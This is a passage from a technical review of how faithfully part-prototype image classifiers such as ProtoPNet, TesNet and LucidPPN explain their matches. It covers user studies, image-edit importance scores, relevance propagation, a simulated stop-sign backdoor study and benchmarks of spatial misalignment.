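Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE for testing only two prototype networks on one dataset and for asking for fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently. They also consider ProtoPNet's rectangles misleading, because a rectangle can include part of a bird when the strongest activation is on the background. In their own study, they outlined the area where activation was above 70%.

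They tested six prototype networks on images of birds, cars and a small ImageNet set of cats, dogs and other animals. For comparison, they included ACE, a method that groups similar image patches but does not classify them. Their participants also came from Mechanical Turk and had to answer all seven practice questions correctly to take part. The published totals count judgements rather than people.

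In the first test, participants saw two prototypes from different methods and chose the one whose outlined region better identified the animal or car. In the second, they saw two pairs, each with a prototype and its match in a new photograph, and chose the pair whose regions were conceptually closer. They could also answer "Both" or "None" in these two tests. In the third, they saw the ten prototypes that best matched a photograph and guessed which class the network had predicted.

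| Method | Prototype acceptable | Match acceptable | Prediction guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People almost always found TesNet's prototypes acceptable on their own, but they accepted fewer than half of its matches. They could see what a prototype showed and still disagree that the new photograph contained the same thing. The results for matches come from 1,984 comparisons, so the low figures are unlikely to be due to chance.

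The exact percentages are less certain. The instructions first told participants to select the closer pair and then mentioned "Both", so some people may have picked one pair when they found both acceptable, which would make the figures too low. The study also had no reference set of expert-chosen matches to show how often people accept a good match in this format.

The third column looks much better, but participants could get most of these answers right without judging any resemblance. Each prototype came with a class number and a relative confidence, and the instructions told participants to use these numbers. If seven of the ten prototypes had the same class number, that class was probably the prediction. The high figures show that people can follow the last step of the calculation. ProtoPool did badly here because its prototypes belong to several classes and it needs many more of them.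 With only the ten best prototypes, 12% of ProtoPool's original decisions on the birds stayed the same. The researchers left the changed decisions out of the guessing test.

The papers on later designs, including ProtoViT and LucidPPN, also report user studies. None of the studies described here showed people a bird classifier with car prototypes, so it is unknown how many of the colour matches people would accept.

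Davoodi and colleagues also offer an explanation for the poor matches. A part-prototype network is trained to separate classes, so a patch only has to be closer to the right class's prototype than to the others, not close in any absolute sense. In one test, TesNet classified about 88% of the ImageNet photographs correctly with just seven prototypes, one for each class, although the prototypes looked very different from their matches. Similarly, the blue part of a car can help to identify a lazuli bunting as long as it is closer to that bird's feathers than to those of other species.

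## Editing images to learn which visual property a prototype responds to

Baniecki and Biecek suspected that blue feathers matched blue cars because of their colour, but they did not recolour a bird to check. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* had introduced a method for this kind of check in 2020. The method changes one visual property of a photograph at a time, measures how much a prototype's similarity score falls, and shows the results next to the prototype as part of the explanation.

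### Five edits and two scores

The method covers five properties:

- **Hue.** The program shifts every colour along the colour circle, so a blue bird turns purple.
- **Saturation.** It blends the photograph with its greyscale version, so the colours fade.
- **Contrast.** It blends the photograph with a single shade of grey, the average of the greyscale version.
- **Texture.** A denoising filter smooths away fine feather patterns but mostly keeps the bird's outline.
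- **Shape.** It displaces the pixels along a sine wave in both directions, so outlines become wavy.

The researchers tuned the edits so that each moved the backbone's latent vectors by the same average distance. People can clearly see the edits at this strength, but the network's representations of the edited photographs stay close to those of the originals.

Write g for a prototype's score on the original photograph and ĝ for its score on the edited one. The local importance of a property, for one prototype and one photograph, is

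φ_local = g − ĝ

Both scores come from the same grid position, so a match elsewhere in the image cannot offset the effect of the edit. In normal use, the prototype could match elsewhere, and the class total might then fall by less than φ_local.

The global importance describes the prototype in general. It averages the local values over all training photographs k, weighted by the original scores:

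φ_global = Σ_k (φ_local,k · g_k) / Σ_k g_k

The weights are included because recolouring a photograph without visible feet reveals little about what a foot prototype responds to. The table gives invented scores for a foot prototype.

| Training photograph | Original | After hue edit | After shape edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red feet in full view | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Red feet partly hidden | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
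| No feet visible | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The local importances of hue are 3.0, 1.5 and 0.1, so its global importance is (3.0 × 5.0 + 1.5 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 9.5 = 2.2. The global importance of shape is 0.3. This prototype therefore responds mainly to red and hardly to the outline of a foot.

The weighting works less well on a full training set. CUB-200-2011 has 5,994 training photographs, about 30 per species. If the prototype scored 5.0 on its own species and 0.5 on every other photograph, the other species would account for 95% of the total weight. A hue importance of 3.0 on the prototype's own species and 0.1 elsewhere would give a global value of only 0.24. The properties may still rank in the same order, but an average over clear matches only would be more informative.

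Tuning the edits to the same latent distance strengthens the edit for any property the backbone hardly responds to. The scores are therefore better for comparing two prototypes on hue than for deciding whether a network relies more on hue or on texture.

### Red feet and striped faces

The researchers applied the method to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes that classified 78.3% of the bird photographs correctly. Most global scores were positive, as expected if weakening a property usually weakens the match. Saturation and contrast had moderate effects on all prototypes. Shape, texture and especially hue mattered a lot to some prototypes and little to others.

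Four prototypes of the white pelican looked similar but had different local explanations. One responded mostly to shape and contrast, two to hue, and one to texture. The researchers find this reasonable for a white bird with a long neck. But pure white has no hue to shift, so the effect of hue probably came from the orange bill or slight tints in the photograph.

The appearance of some prototypes was misleading. One that showed webbed feet stood for red feet, though a person might expect it to match other birds with webbed feet. Hue was important for this prototype and shape was not very important, and the highest-scoring test photographs of other species confirmed that it responded to red feet. Another prototype showed a red eye, but hue mattered little, and its best matches in other species had dark and light stripes around the eye. A green patch from a spotted catbird matched a bird of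 a different colour because both had a dotted pattern.

Looking at the photographs that best match a prototype is a useful check because they are unedited. But the paper reports this check for only a couple of prototypes, and the explanations of the others can't be checked against known correct answers. The researchers also didn't test whether the explanations help users predict what the network will do.

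Their check of stability is weaker. They recomputed the global scores on the test photographs and report no significant difference from the training photographs, citing extremely small p-values. But in the Welch t-test they used, a small p-value indicates a difference. With 2,000 prototypes, the difference could be significant and still too small to matter. In any case, the test compares averages over all prototypes, so it cannot show whether each prototype keeps its own profile.

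### Untested properties, combinations and side effects

The method can only find properties that someone thought to edit. None of the five edits targets compression, so the method cannot identify compression as the cause of a match. It may even identify the wrong cause, because a denoising filter probably removes compression traces along with feather detail, so a prototype that depends on those traces would appear to depend on texture.

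An edit meant to change one property can also change another. Shifting the hue of a pure blue pixel by a tenth of the colour circle changes its red, green and blue values from (0, 0, 255) to (153, 0, 255). By the usual greyscale formula, its brightness rises from 29 to 75, so a prototype that responds only to dark patches would seem to respond to hue. The contrast edit weakens colours because it blends every pixel with the same grey, which brings the pixel's three colour values closer together. The researchers mention that denoising may slightly alter shape, and leave such interactions to future work.

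Properties that matter only in combination are harder to find. Suppose a foot prototype scores 5.0 on a patch and responds strongly if either the hue or the shape is right. Changing the hue lowers the score to 4.8 and changing the shape lowers it to 4.7, so neither seems important. Changing both lowers it to 1.5. This drop of 3.5 is 3.0 more than the sum of the two separate drops, and only editing both properties together can reveal it. With five properties there are ten pairs to test, which would triple the number of edited photographs.

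### An edit for an invisible cue

The same formula works for any property that researchers can change. To test for compression, they could compress each photograph, record the score at the same position and calculate φ_local, much as Hoffmann and colleagues compared scores on two copies of a photograph. This edit would have to differ from the original five in three details.

The strength of a compression edit should depend on what people can see. Tuning it to reach a fixed latent distance could make the edit visible, and it would then no longer test an invisible cue. Viewers who compare the two copies should be unable to tell them apart.

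The sign of a prototype's importance also matters. Compressing a clean photograph adds a trace, so a prototype that contains the trace should score higher afterwards and have a negative importance. In a network trained with compression on half the species, prototypes for the other half should score lower and have a positive importance. The average over all 2,000 prototypes could then be close to zero even though the cue affects nearly every one, so researchers should average the two groups separately.

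Finally, researchers would need a network trained without the cue as a control for lost detail. The same approach could test whether a prototype responds to a scanner's noise pattern or a camera's sharpening, but only if someone suspects that effect and can reproduce it.

### LucidPPN: a separate branch for colour

Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2025), in *LucidPPN*, object that an explanation such as "color is important" leaves the user asking which colour. Their network separates colour from other visual properties before comparing the image with prototypes.

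One of the network's two branches, a ConvNeXt-tiny backbone, receives a greyscale copy of the photograph. The other receives a colour copy shrunk to the size of the prototype grid, 28 by 28 pixels, and processes each pixel separately, so it can register colours but not outlines. Each branch gives every prototype a value between 0 and 1 at every grid position. The network multiplies the two values, keeps each prototype's highest product and averages these for each class. In one explanation for a lazuli bunting, the four matches score 0.9 × 1.0, 1.0 × 1.0, 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.8 × 0.9, which average 0.86. The user sees grey patches, a bar of colours and the two scores for each match.

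Training also aligns the prototypes with parts of the bird. For example, the first prototype of every species shows the head. A separate network, PDiscoNet, provides the outlines of the parts, which it learns from species labels alone. An additional loss trains the greyscale branch to recognise as many species as it can without colour.

The table gives accuracy on four datasets. The last column shows a single-branch control that receives colour photographs and has the same training on parts.

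| Dataset | PIP-Net | LucidPPN | Single branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 84.3% | 81.5% | 86.6% |
| Cars | 88.2% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Dogs | 80.8% | 79.4% | 82.7% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.6% |

LucidPPN did better than PIP-Net on cars and flowers and worse on birds and dogs. Compared with the control, separating colour lowered accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on birds but only 0.3 on cars, where a car's colour is little help in identifying its model.

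Pach and colleagues also changed the hue of the bird photographs at random, while keeping each pixel's brightness constant. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, so it relied heavily on colour. LucidPPN's fell from 81.9% to 71.7%. Its greyscale branch alone stayed at 80.3% because its input did not change. Colour added only 1.6 points on normal photographs, but the wrong colour lowered accuracy by more than 10. This is probably because LucidPPN multiplies the colour and shape scores, so a colour score near zero cancels even a perfect match in shape.

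These figures describe how LucidPPN uses colour. An ordinary ProtoPNet has no loss that makes it learn as much as possible without colour, so its prototypes may use colour quite differently.

### What users learned from the split

In the first of two user studies, 90 crowdworkers saw prototypes for a network's two most probable species, without any scores, and guessed which species the network had chosen. With 30 people per network, they were right 60.0% of the time for PIP-Net, 67.9% for LucidPPN and 69.9% for the single branch, compared with 50% for random guessing.

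LucidPPN's lead over PIP-Net is only just significant, even in a one-sided test (p = 0.044). LucidPPN also always showed four prototypes per species, while PIP-Net often showed fewer. Most importantly, the single branch did at least as well without separating colour, so Pach and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the alignment with bird parts.

The second study tested the separation. Forty workers looked at one part of a bird and rated how much colour had influenced the prediction. Pach and colleagues counted colour as important if LucidPPN was right but its greyscale branch, used on its own, was wrong, and as unimportant if both were right. Workers who saw only the pictures were correct 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Those who also saw the two scores were correct 60.9% of the time.

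Even with separate grey and coloured patches, workers could not tell whether colour had mattered. The scores helped, but workers still got about four in ten answers wrong. The task may have been partly unfair, because the right answer depended on the whole prediction and workers saw only one randomly chosen part.

Shape and texture remain mixed in the greyscale branch, and Pach and colleagues leave separating them to future work. This is harder than removing colour because no simple conversion removes texture and leaves shape intact. A feather pattern consists of small shapes, and smoothing it away can blur the edge of a wing. The greyscale branch also receives contrast and brightness, so the difference between black and white wings can affect its output, although most people would call that a difference in colour. Compression traces in an image's brightness would also reach this branch,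 and the explanation would attribute their effect to shape and texture.

### Generated counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows what a photograph would look like if one thing in it were different. Image generators can now change the colour of a bird's beak without changing its wings, whereas a hue shift recolours the whole photograph. Nauta and Seifert encouraged experiments that use part-prototype networks to produce counterfactual explanations, but no one seems to have published a test of a trained part-prototype classifier on photorealistic counterfactual images.

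*FunnyBirds* (2023) uses computer-drawn birds whose beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail researchers can swap one at a time. Only 510 of the 1,000 ProtoPNet patches examined overlapped the same body part as their prototype. *ProtoQuant* (2026) uses the dataset to compare newer prototype networks. But the drawings lack the fine plumage and camera traces found in photographs, so a prototype that passes tests on them could still fail on real birds.

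Researchers have made more realistic edited images, but for testing other kinds of models. *SUB* (2025), which tests concept bottleneck models, contains generated images of 33 species from CUB-200-2011 with one attribute replaced, such as a cardinal with a needle-shaped beak. The images show different individual birds, so a change in score could come from the pose or the background. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) therefore introduces synCUB, which shows the same bird before and after a single change. It is meant to test sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activations into simpler components, but φ_local would also work on these pairs.

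Results on SUB show why such a test also needs unedited photographs. In *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026), a model that predicts attributes ranked the substituted eye colour above the species' usual one in 77.5% of the edited images. It did the same in 65.8% of real photographs, most of which showed the usual colour. Much of its apparent response to the edit was therefore an existing bias toward the substituted colour.

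Weng, Feragen and Bigdeli (2025), in *Patronus*, built an image generator that takes prototype scores as input. They raise one score, keep the others fixed and look at what changes in the picture. If something unrelated changes too, the generator may have learned an unwanted correlation. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, generate pictures that strongly activate one channel of an ordinary classifier and use them as its prototypes. Such a picture does not show which of its properties activated the channel.

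Generated edits also make unintended changes. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks that the changes fall mainly within the intended region, using thresholds for differences in colour and structure. This can catch a wing that changed along with the beak, but faint changes across the whole picture could stay below the thresholds and still affect a prototype's score. To control for this, researchers could also have the generator reproduce the photograph unedited, then subtract the edited version's score from that copy's score instead of the original's.

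## Tracing where in the image a prototype gets its evidence

A hue edit can show that a prototype responds to red, but it recolours the whole photograph, so the red could be on the bird's feet or on a berry behind it. Users rely on the heat map to know which. However, the heat map is enlarged from a coarse grid of scores, and the evidence for a score can come from well outside its square.

A latent vector's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. Each convolutional layer computes a value from a small neighbourhood in the layer below, so the receptive field grows with every layer. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out that with a deep backbone, a single similarity score may depend on the entire image. They also found that ProtoPNet's code computes the size of the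 receptive field but never uses it.

### A watermark that raises the score of a head

In an invented example, a latent vector has one number for shape and one for a watermark in the corner of the photograph. The watermark affects the corner's latent vector at full strength. It also affects the head's, at half strength, because the head's receptive field includes the corner. The prototype, (0.8, 0.5), comes from a bird's head in a watermarked photograph. The similarity scores use ProtoPNet's formula with ε = 0.0001.

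| Grid position | Vector with watermark | Score | Vector without watermark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | (0.7, 0.5) | 4.61 | (0.7, 0) | 1.58 |
| Corner | (0.1, 1) | 0.85 | (0.1, 0) | 0.85 |

The watermark adds 3.03 points to the match, all at the head, and doesn't change the corner's score. The heat map is therefore bright on the head and dark on the watermark, so a user would take this for a good head prototype. The opposite error can also occur, where the heat map highlights a branch but much of the evidence comes from the bird.

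### Passing a match score back to the pixels

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, replace the enlarged grid with a method called Prototypical Relevance Propagation, or PRP. It starts from a prototype's similarity score and divides it among the pixels by going backwards through the network:

1. The grid position with the best match receives the whole score, and all other positions receive nothing.
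2. The method divides the score among the 128 numbers in that position's latent vector. Each number gets a share proportional to 1/(d + ε), where d is the squared difference between the patch and the prototype in that number.
3. Each unit in the backbone passes its share back to the inputs that raised its value, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has received 2 points and its two positive inputs contributed 3 and 1, they get 1.5 and 0.5 points. Inputs that lowered its value get none.
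4. A slightly different rule, which takes the range of possible pixel values into account, divides the points among the pixels.

The third and fourth steps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method for explaining ordinary classifiers.

In the watermark example, the squared difference is 0.01 for shape and 0 for the watermark. The second step therefore splits the score between them in the ratio 99 to 10,000, which gives the watermark's number 99% of it. The later steps should pass most of that share back to the corner, which the enlarged grid left dark.

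One weakness of the rule is that shape gets only 1% of the points in this calculation, even though a badly wrong shape would have ruined the match. The rule gives more points to numbers that agree closely, so a number that is nearly the same in every photograph could also get a large share without helping to separate the classes. A PRP map shows where the matching features come from, not how far the score would fall without them.

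### Yellow squares on stop signs

Gautam and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on LISA, a dataset of traffic signs filmed from a car. They sorted the signs into five classes and pasted a yellow square that looks like a sticky note onto stop signs in the training images. They trained one network on images with the square on every stop sign and another on images with it on half of them. In a third dataset, 15% of the stop signs had the square and were labeled "speed limit". This imitates a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a trigger that makes the network fail on demand.

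The researchers then looked at the ordinary heat maps, removed the prototypes that seemed to show the square (two, two and one, respectively) and retrained the final layer. The table gives the share of stop signs that each network classified correctly.

| Training images | Test stop signs | Original network | Suspects removed | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on all stop signs | With square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
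| | Without | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Square on half | With square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Without | 94.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Square on 15%, labelled "speed limit" | With square | 1.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| | Without | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |

In the first network, the removal seemed to work until retraining brought accuracy on signs with a square back to 88.8%, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%. The eight remaining prototypes must still have contained information about the square, although their heat maps barely showed it. The backdoor also survived the repair, and the third network still misclassified 97.5% of the stop signs with a square.

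Donnelly and colleagues' user study could not show whether the prototypes left after removal still responded to the coloured squares. In Gautam and colleagues' networks, the remaining prototypes did respond to the yellow square.

For the network with the square on half of the signs, the PRP maps put relevance on the square for all ten stop-sign prototypes, strongly for seven of them. Two of the other three responded strongly even to random noise and had apparently learned nothing useful. Yet this network recognised 94.6% of the signs without a square. So although a prototype can draw much of its score from the square, the network can use other evidence to recognise a sign without one.

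The researchers also found a confounder that nobody had planted. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs, 15% to 20% of the horse pictures have a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, the ordinary heat map highlighted a lower corner containing both grass and the watermark, while the PRP map highlighted the watermark's text. Other prototypes responded to a horse's mouth, its legs or the presence of a rider.

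To check the maps, the researchers started with a random image and added the pixels of a stop sign in order of relevance. Averaged over 50 signs, the similarity score rose faster with the order from PRP than with the order from the enlarged grid.

### Sorting images by their relevance maps

Gautam and colleagues could not remove the square by deleting prototypes, so they propose finding the affected training images, discarding them and retraining. Each image in the affected class has ten PRP maps, one for each of the class's prototypes. They shrank the maps to 80 by 80 pixels and used multi-view clustering, which groups items by combining several descriptions of each one. They set the number of groups to two and checked how well these separated images with a square from images without one.

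For comparison, they used SpRAy, an older method that clusters images using one LRP map per image. They also ran SpRAy on the ten PRP maps joined into one input. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the F1 score for the group with squares.

| Method | Square on half | Square on 20% | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy, one LRP map | 64.7% (0.45) | 72.9% (0.04) | 97.6% (0.91) |
| SpRAy, ten PRP maps | 53.6% (0.68) | 76.3% (0.08) | 80.2% (0.02) |
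| SiMVC | 99.4% (0.99) | 98.0% (0.95) | 79.4% (0.60) |
| CoMVC | 100% (1.00) | 97.3% (0.92) | 78.6% (0.57) |
| Co-Reg | 99.6% (0.99) | 94.5% (0.86) | 99.4% (0.98) |
| WMSC | 99.4% (0.99) | 97.4% (0.93) | 99.4% (0.98) |
| MCGC | 67.5% (0.72) | 80.0% (0.61) | 91.6% (0.76) |

Co-Reg and WMSC worked well in all three cases. SiMVC and CoMVC, which use neural networks, did poorly on the backdoor. SpRAy did well on the backdoor with a single LRP map, probably because that map also includes evidence against the speed-limit label. The F1 scores in the backdoor column are more informative than accuracy, because when 20% of the images have a square, calling every image clean would be about 80% accurate.

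With the square on half of the signs, SpRAy could not separate the images with a square from the clean ones using a single prototype's maps. Its best result put all 696 images with a square in the same group as 643 of the 696 clean ones. Joining all ten maps did not help SpRAy either, so the improvement depended on how the other algorithms combined them.

Someone still has to look at the two groups and recognise the square. Gautam and colleagues also don't report the accuracy of a network retrained on the cleaned images, which would show whether the remedy works. Sorting can't help if every image of a class has the artefact, because discarding the affected images would discard the whole class. This is the case for the first stop-sign network and for the bird species whose photographs Hoffmann and colleagues compressed.

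### How often the usual display misses the evidence

Xu-Darme and colleagues measured the error of the enlarged grid in ProtoPNet and in ProtoTree, which keeps only the best grid position before enlarging. They compared the enlarged grid with PRP and with SmoothGrads, which measures how strongly each pixel affects the score and averages the result over noisy copies of the image.

The deletion test blacked out the pixels that a map ranked as most important, in steps of 0.1% up to 2% of the image, which is about the area of one grid square. If the map has found the evidence, the similarity score at the original position should fall sharply. The table, based on the paper's shorter version, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, gives the average share of the score that remained over these steps for matches in test photographs, so lower values are better.

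| Network and backbone | Photographs | Enlarged grid | PRP | SmoothGrads | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | Birds, cropped | 74% | 70% | 68% | 94% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Birds, cropped | 71% | 61% | 66% | 93% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Cars | 88% | 68% | 71% | 94% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Birds | 95% | 65% | 82% | 98% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Cars | 91% | 71% | 84% | 97% |

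For ProtoTree's bird matches, the enlarged grid was barely better than a random map. The differences were smaller for ProtoPNet on birds, probably because the bird fills most of a cropped photograph, so even a poor map is likely to land on it. Blacked-out pixels might lower a score simply because they are unlike anything in training, so the researchers kept the deleted area small.

Extending the test to 10% of the image showed that the evidence covers a larger area in some networks than in others. When PRP was used to select the pixels, the average prototype in a ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 lost more than 80% of its score before 2% of the pixels were removed. In ProtoTree, and in ProtoPNet with VGG-19, the same loss required removing about 7% of the pixels, or three and a half grid squares.

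Xu-Darme and colleagues also used the bird outlines in CUB-200-2011 to check whether the displayed evidence lay on the bird. They counted a match as background if less than 5% of the highlighted pixels overlapped the bird. With the enlarged grid, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of its matches in test photographs were background. With PRP, both figures were 0.5%. A user who trusted the enlarged grid could therefore delete a third of the prototypes as background when most of them were not.

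The 5% threshold is lenient, though. A match would pass even if nine-tenths of the important pixels were on a branch and one-tenth on the bird. The result shows that almost every match used some of the bird, but the background may have contributed too. In the ProtoPNet with VGG-19, 16.6% of test matches still counted as background with PRP, so display errors don't explain all of the apparent reliance on background.

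### Changing the pixels outside the box

A more direct check is to alter the photograph only outside the highlighted region. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation's misalignment as the largest change in a prototype's scores that altering only those outside pixels can cause. If the region contained all the evidence, the misalignment would be zero.

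The researchers can't try every alteration, so they search for a harmful one. For each test photograph of a bird, they take the prototype with the highest score and draw a box around the highest 10% of values in its enlarged heat map. They then try to lower the score by changing only pixels outside the box, using projected gradient descent, the attack used in the Head on Stomach experiment. The search takes 40 steps and can change a pixel value by up to 0.4. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 13 times the limit in the Head on Stomach experiment.

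The four effects measured are box shift, score drop, rank change and the change in accuracy. Box shift is 1 minus the ratio of the old and new boxes' overlap to their combined area. Score drop is the fall in the highest score as a share of the original. Rank change is how many more prototypes of other species now outscore the chosen one. All the networks had a ResNet-34 backbone, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

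| Network | Box shift | Score drop | Rank change | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, with remedy | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| TesNet, with remedy | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, with remedy | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2% → 77.4% |
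| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, with remedy | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9% → 78.0% |

The score of ProtoPNet's best match fell by almost a quarter although nothing inside the box had changed, while TesNet's fell by only 3.4%. Sacha and colleagues trained TesNet without two of its special losses, found it just as stable, and concluded that its stability probably came from its similarity function. ProtoPNet's similarity function is steepest where the match is best, so the same small shift in a latent vector lowers its score more.

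The score drop is therefore a poor way to compare the receptive fields of different networks. TesNet's accuracy fell by 5.8 percentage points, not much less than ProtoPNet's 8.2, and ProtoTree's fell by 12.1 points although its score dropped by only 6.5%. Evidently, a small relative change in score can change the predicted label when the classes have similar scores.

The backbone also matters. With VGG-16, ProtoPNet's score drop was only 7.0%, which the researchers attribute to a narrower receptive field.

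The benchmark shows that optimised alterations to outside pixels can change a score, but an ordinary change of background may have much less effect.

The remedy has two parts. The first is a loss that runs each training image through the network a second time with everything outside a prototype's region blacked out, and penalises any difference between the two score maps. This makes training about 40% longer. The second covers random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise, which adds almost no training time. On birds, the rectangles alone cut ProtoPNet's score drop to 5.0% and raised its accuracy to 78.6%. On cars, the rectangles alone left the score drop at about 28%, and adding the loss reduced it to as little as 1.3%.

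### Whether a prototype stays on one body part

Other measures test whether a prototype keeps matching the same part of the bird. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* introduced the two that later work has adopted, consistency and stability. Both use the points marking 15 body parts in the CUB-200-2011 photographs. For each photograph, a program centres a 72-by-72-pixel box on the peak of the enlarged heat map and lists the body parts inside it.

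A prototype is consistent if the same body part falls inside its box in at least 80% of the test photographs of its species. With 30 photographs, the threshold is 24, so a prototype whose box contains the beak in 25 of them passes. If the box contains the beak in only 23, the prototype fails unless the box contains another part in at least 24. The consistency score is the share of prototypes that pass.

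A photograph counts toward the stability score only if the box contains exactly the same body parts after the researchers add random noise. If the box moves slightly and loses the throat but keeps the beak, the photograph counts as unstable.

The table gives the range over five backbones.

| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5% | 19.8–28.9% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6% | 53.8–60.4% |
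| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5% | 55.3–62.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4% | 53.5–64.7% |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1% | 58.2–67.5% |
| The paper's own network | 56.5–72.0% | 63.5–72.1% |

Fewer than a third of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, whichever backbone it used, so readers can infer little about the rest from the few good examples in a typical paper. Scores have since risen, and *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports stability 11 to 24 points above earlier networks on four backbones.

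But both scores take the location from the enlarged heat map, so its errors affect them. ProtoTree's low scores may partly reflect a display that often misses the bird. Errors in the map can also raise the scores. In the watermark example, the peak stays on the head whenever the watermark is present, so the prototype could be perfectly consistent even though most of its score comes from the corner. The box also covers about five grid squares, or a tenth of the image, which is large enough to hold most of a bird's head.

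*Tell me why* (2025) applies both scores to FunnyBirds, the dataset of computer-drawn birds, because it has exact annotations of body parts. The annotations make the list of parts more reliable, but they don't show that the score came from those parts.

Measuring consistency should reveal some shortcuts. Donnelly and colleagues placed their coloured squares at random, so a prototype that followed them would land on different body parts in different images. But a prototype that followed a sticky note would pass if the note were always at the bottom of a stop sign, because it would land on the same part of the sign each time.

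In their comparison of prototype networks, Schlinge and colleagues added measures of how distinct the prototypes are. They computed the distances between prototypes of the same class and of different classes, checked whether prototypes match in different places, and introduced a measure based on Shannon entropy. A prototype that scores about the same on everything has high entropy and is of little use for telling classes apart. With four classes, the entropy is 2 bits if the prototype matches all of them equally and 0 bits if it matches only one.

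This can find prototypes like the two that responded to random noise in the stop-sign experiment. It would also give an excellent rating to a prototype that responds only to the auklet's orange square, because that prototype separates auklets from every other species in the training data.

### Networks that keep a match within its pixels

Better maps correct the display afterwards, but another approach is to build the network so that a match depends on fewer pixels. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) does this with PixPNet, which limits the receptive field and uses it, instead of an enlarged grid, to work out which pixels belong to a match.

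Strictly limiting the receptive field of each grid position gives a guarantee that no heat map can. If a position can receive information from only 25% of the image, changing the other 75% cannot affect its score, whether the change is a new background or optimised noise. A change elsewhere could still create a better match at another position, but the displayed location would then move there too. The guarantee locates the evidence only to within the receptive field. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, 25% is a square 112 pixels wide, large enough to include a bird's head and the branch beside it.

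The paper tests its maps with a method similar to the one Gautam and colleagues used. It adds pixels back in order of importance and counts how many it takes to recover the original score. PixPNet's maps did better on this test than both the enlarged grid and PRP.

A narrow receptive field also limits what a prototype can represent, since a feature such as the curve of a long neck may not fit inside it. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* therefore leaves the receptive field as it is and adds a training penalty. The penalty makes the similarities between grid positions in the last layer resemble those in a shallow layer, which has small receptive fields and keeps spatial detail. With ResNet-34, changing the final layer so that each prototype counts only towards its own species raised consistency from 52.9% to 67.5%, and adding the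 penalty raised it to 70.6%.

### A cue inside the right pixels

Suppose a network had no location error, so each latent vector depended only on the 32 by 32 pixels beneath it. In a compressed photograph, the square over the bird's head would still contain both the streaked crown and compression artifacts, and a prototype taken from that square would encode both.

PRP would correctly trace the score to the pixels of the head, because both signals are there. Blacking out those pixels would remove the crown and the traces together, so the map would also pass the deletion test. Altering the background would change nothing, so the misalignment would be zero. Consistency and stability could also be perfect, but removing the traces could still lower the score sharply.

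PRP could expose the yellow square and the watermark because each occupies its own pixels, which a person can look at and identify. Compression traces share their pixels with the bird, so a more precise map only shows the user a smaller part of the bird. Xu-Darme and colleagues make the more general point that showing a network focuses on the object doesn't show that it uses information a person could understand.

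Editing an image property such as compression can separate the two signals, and the edits can be more informative when combined with a method that locates the evidence. Researchers could recompress only the pixels that PRP highlights, then only the remaining pixels, and compare the two changes in score. If recompressing the highlighted pixels caused most of the change, compression traces on the head itself would be raising the match. If recompressing the remaining pixels did, the score would depend on traces elsewhere in the photograph, and both the heat map and the picture of the head would be misleading.
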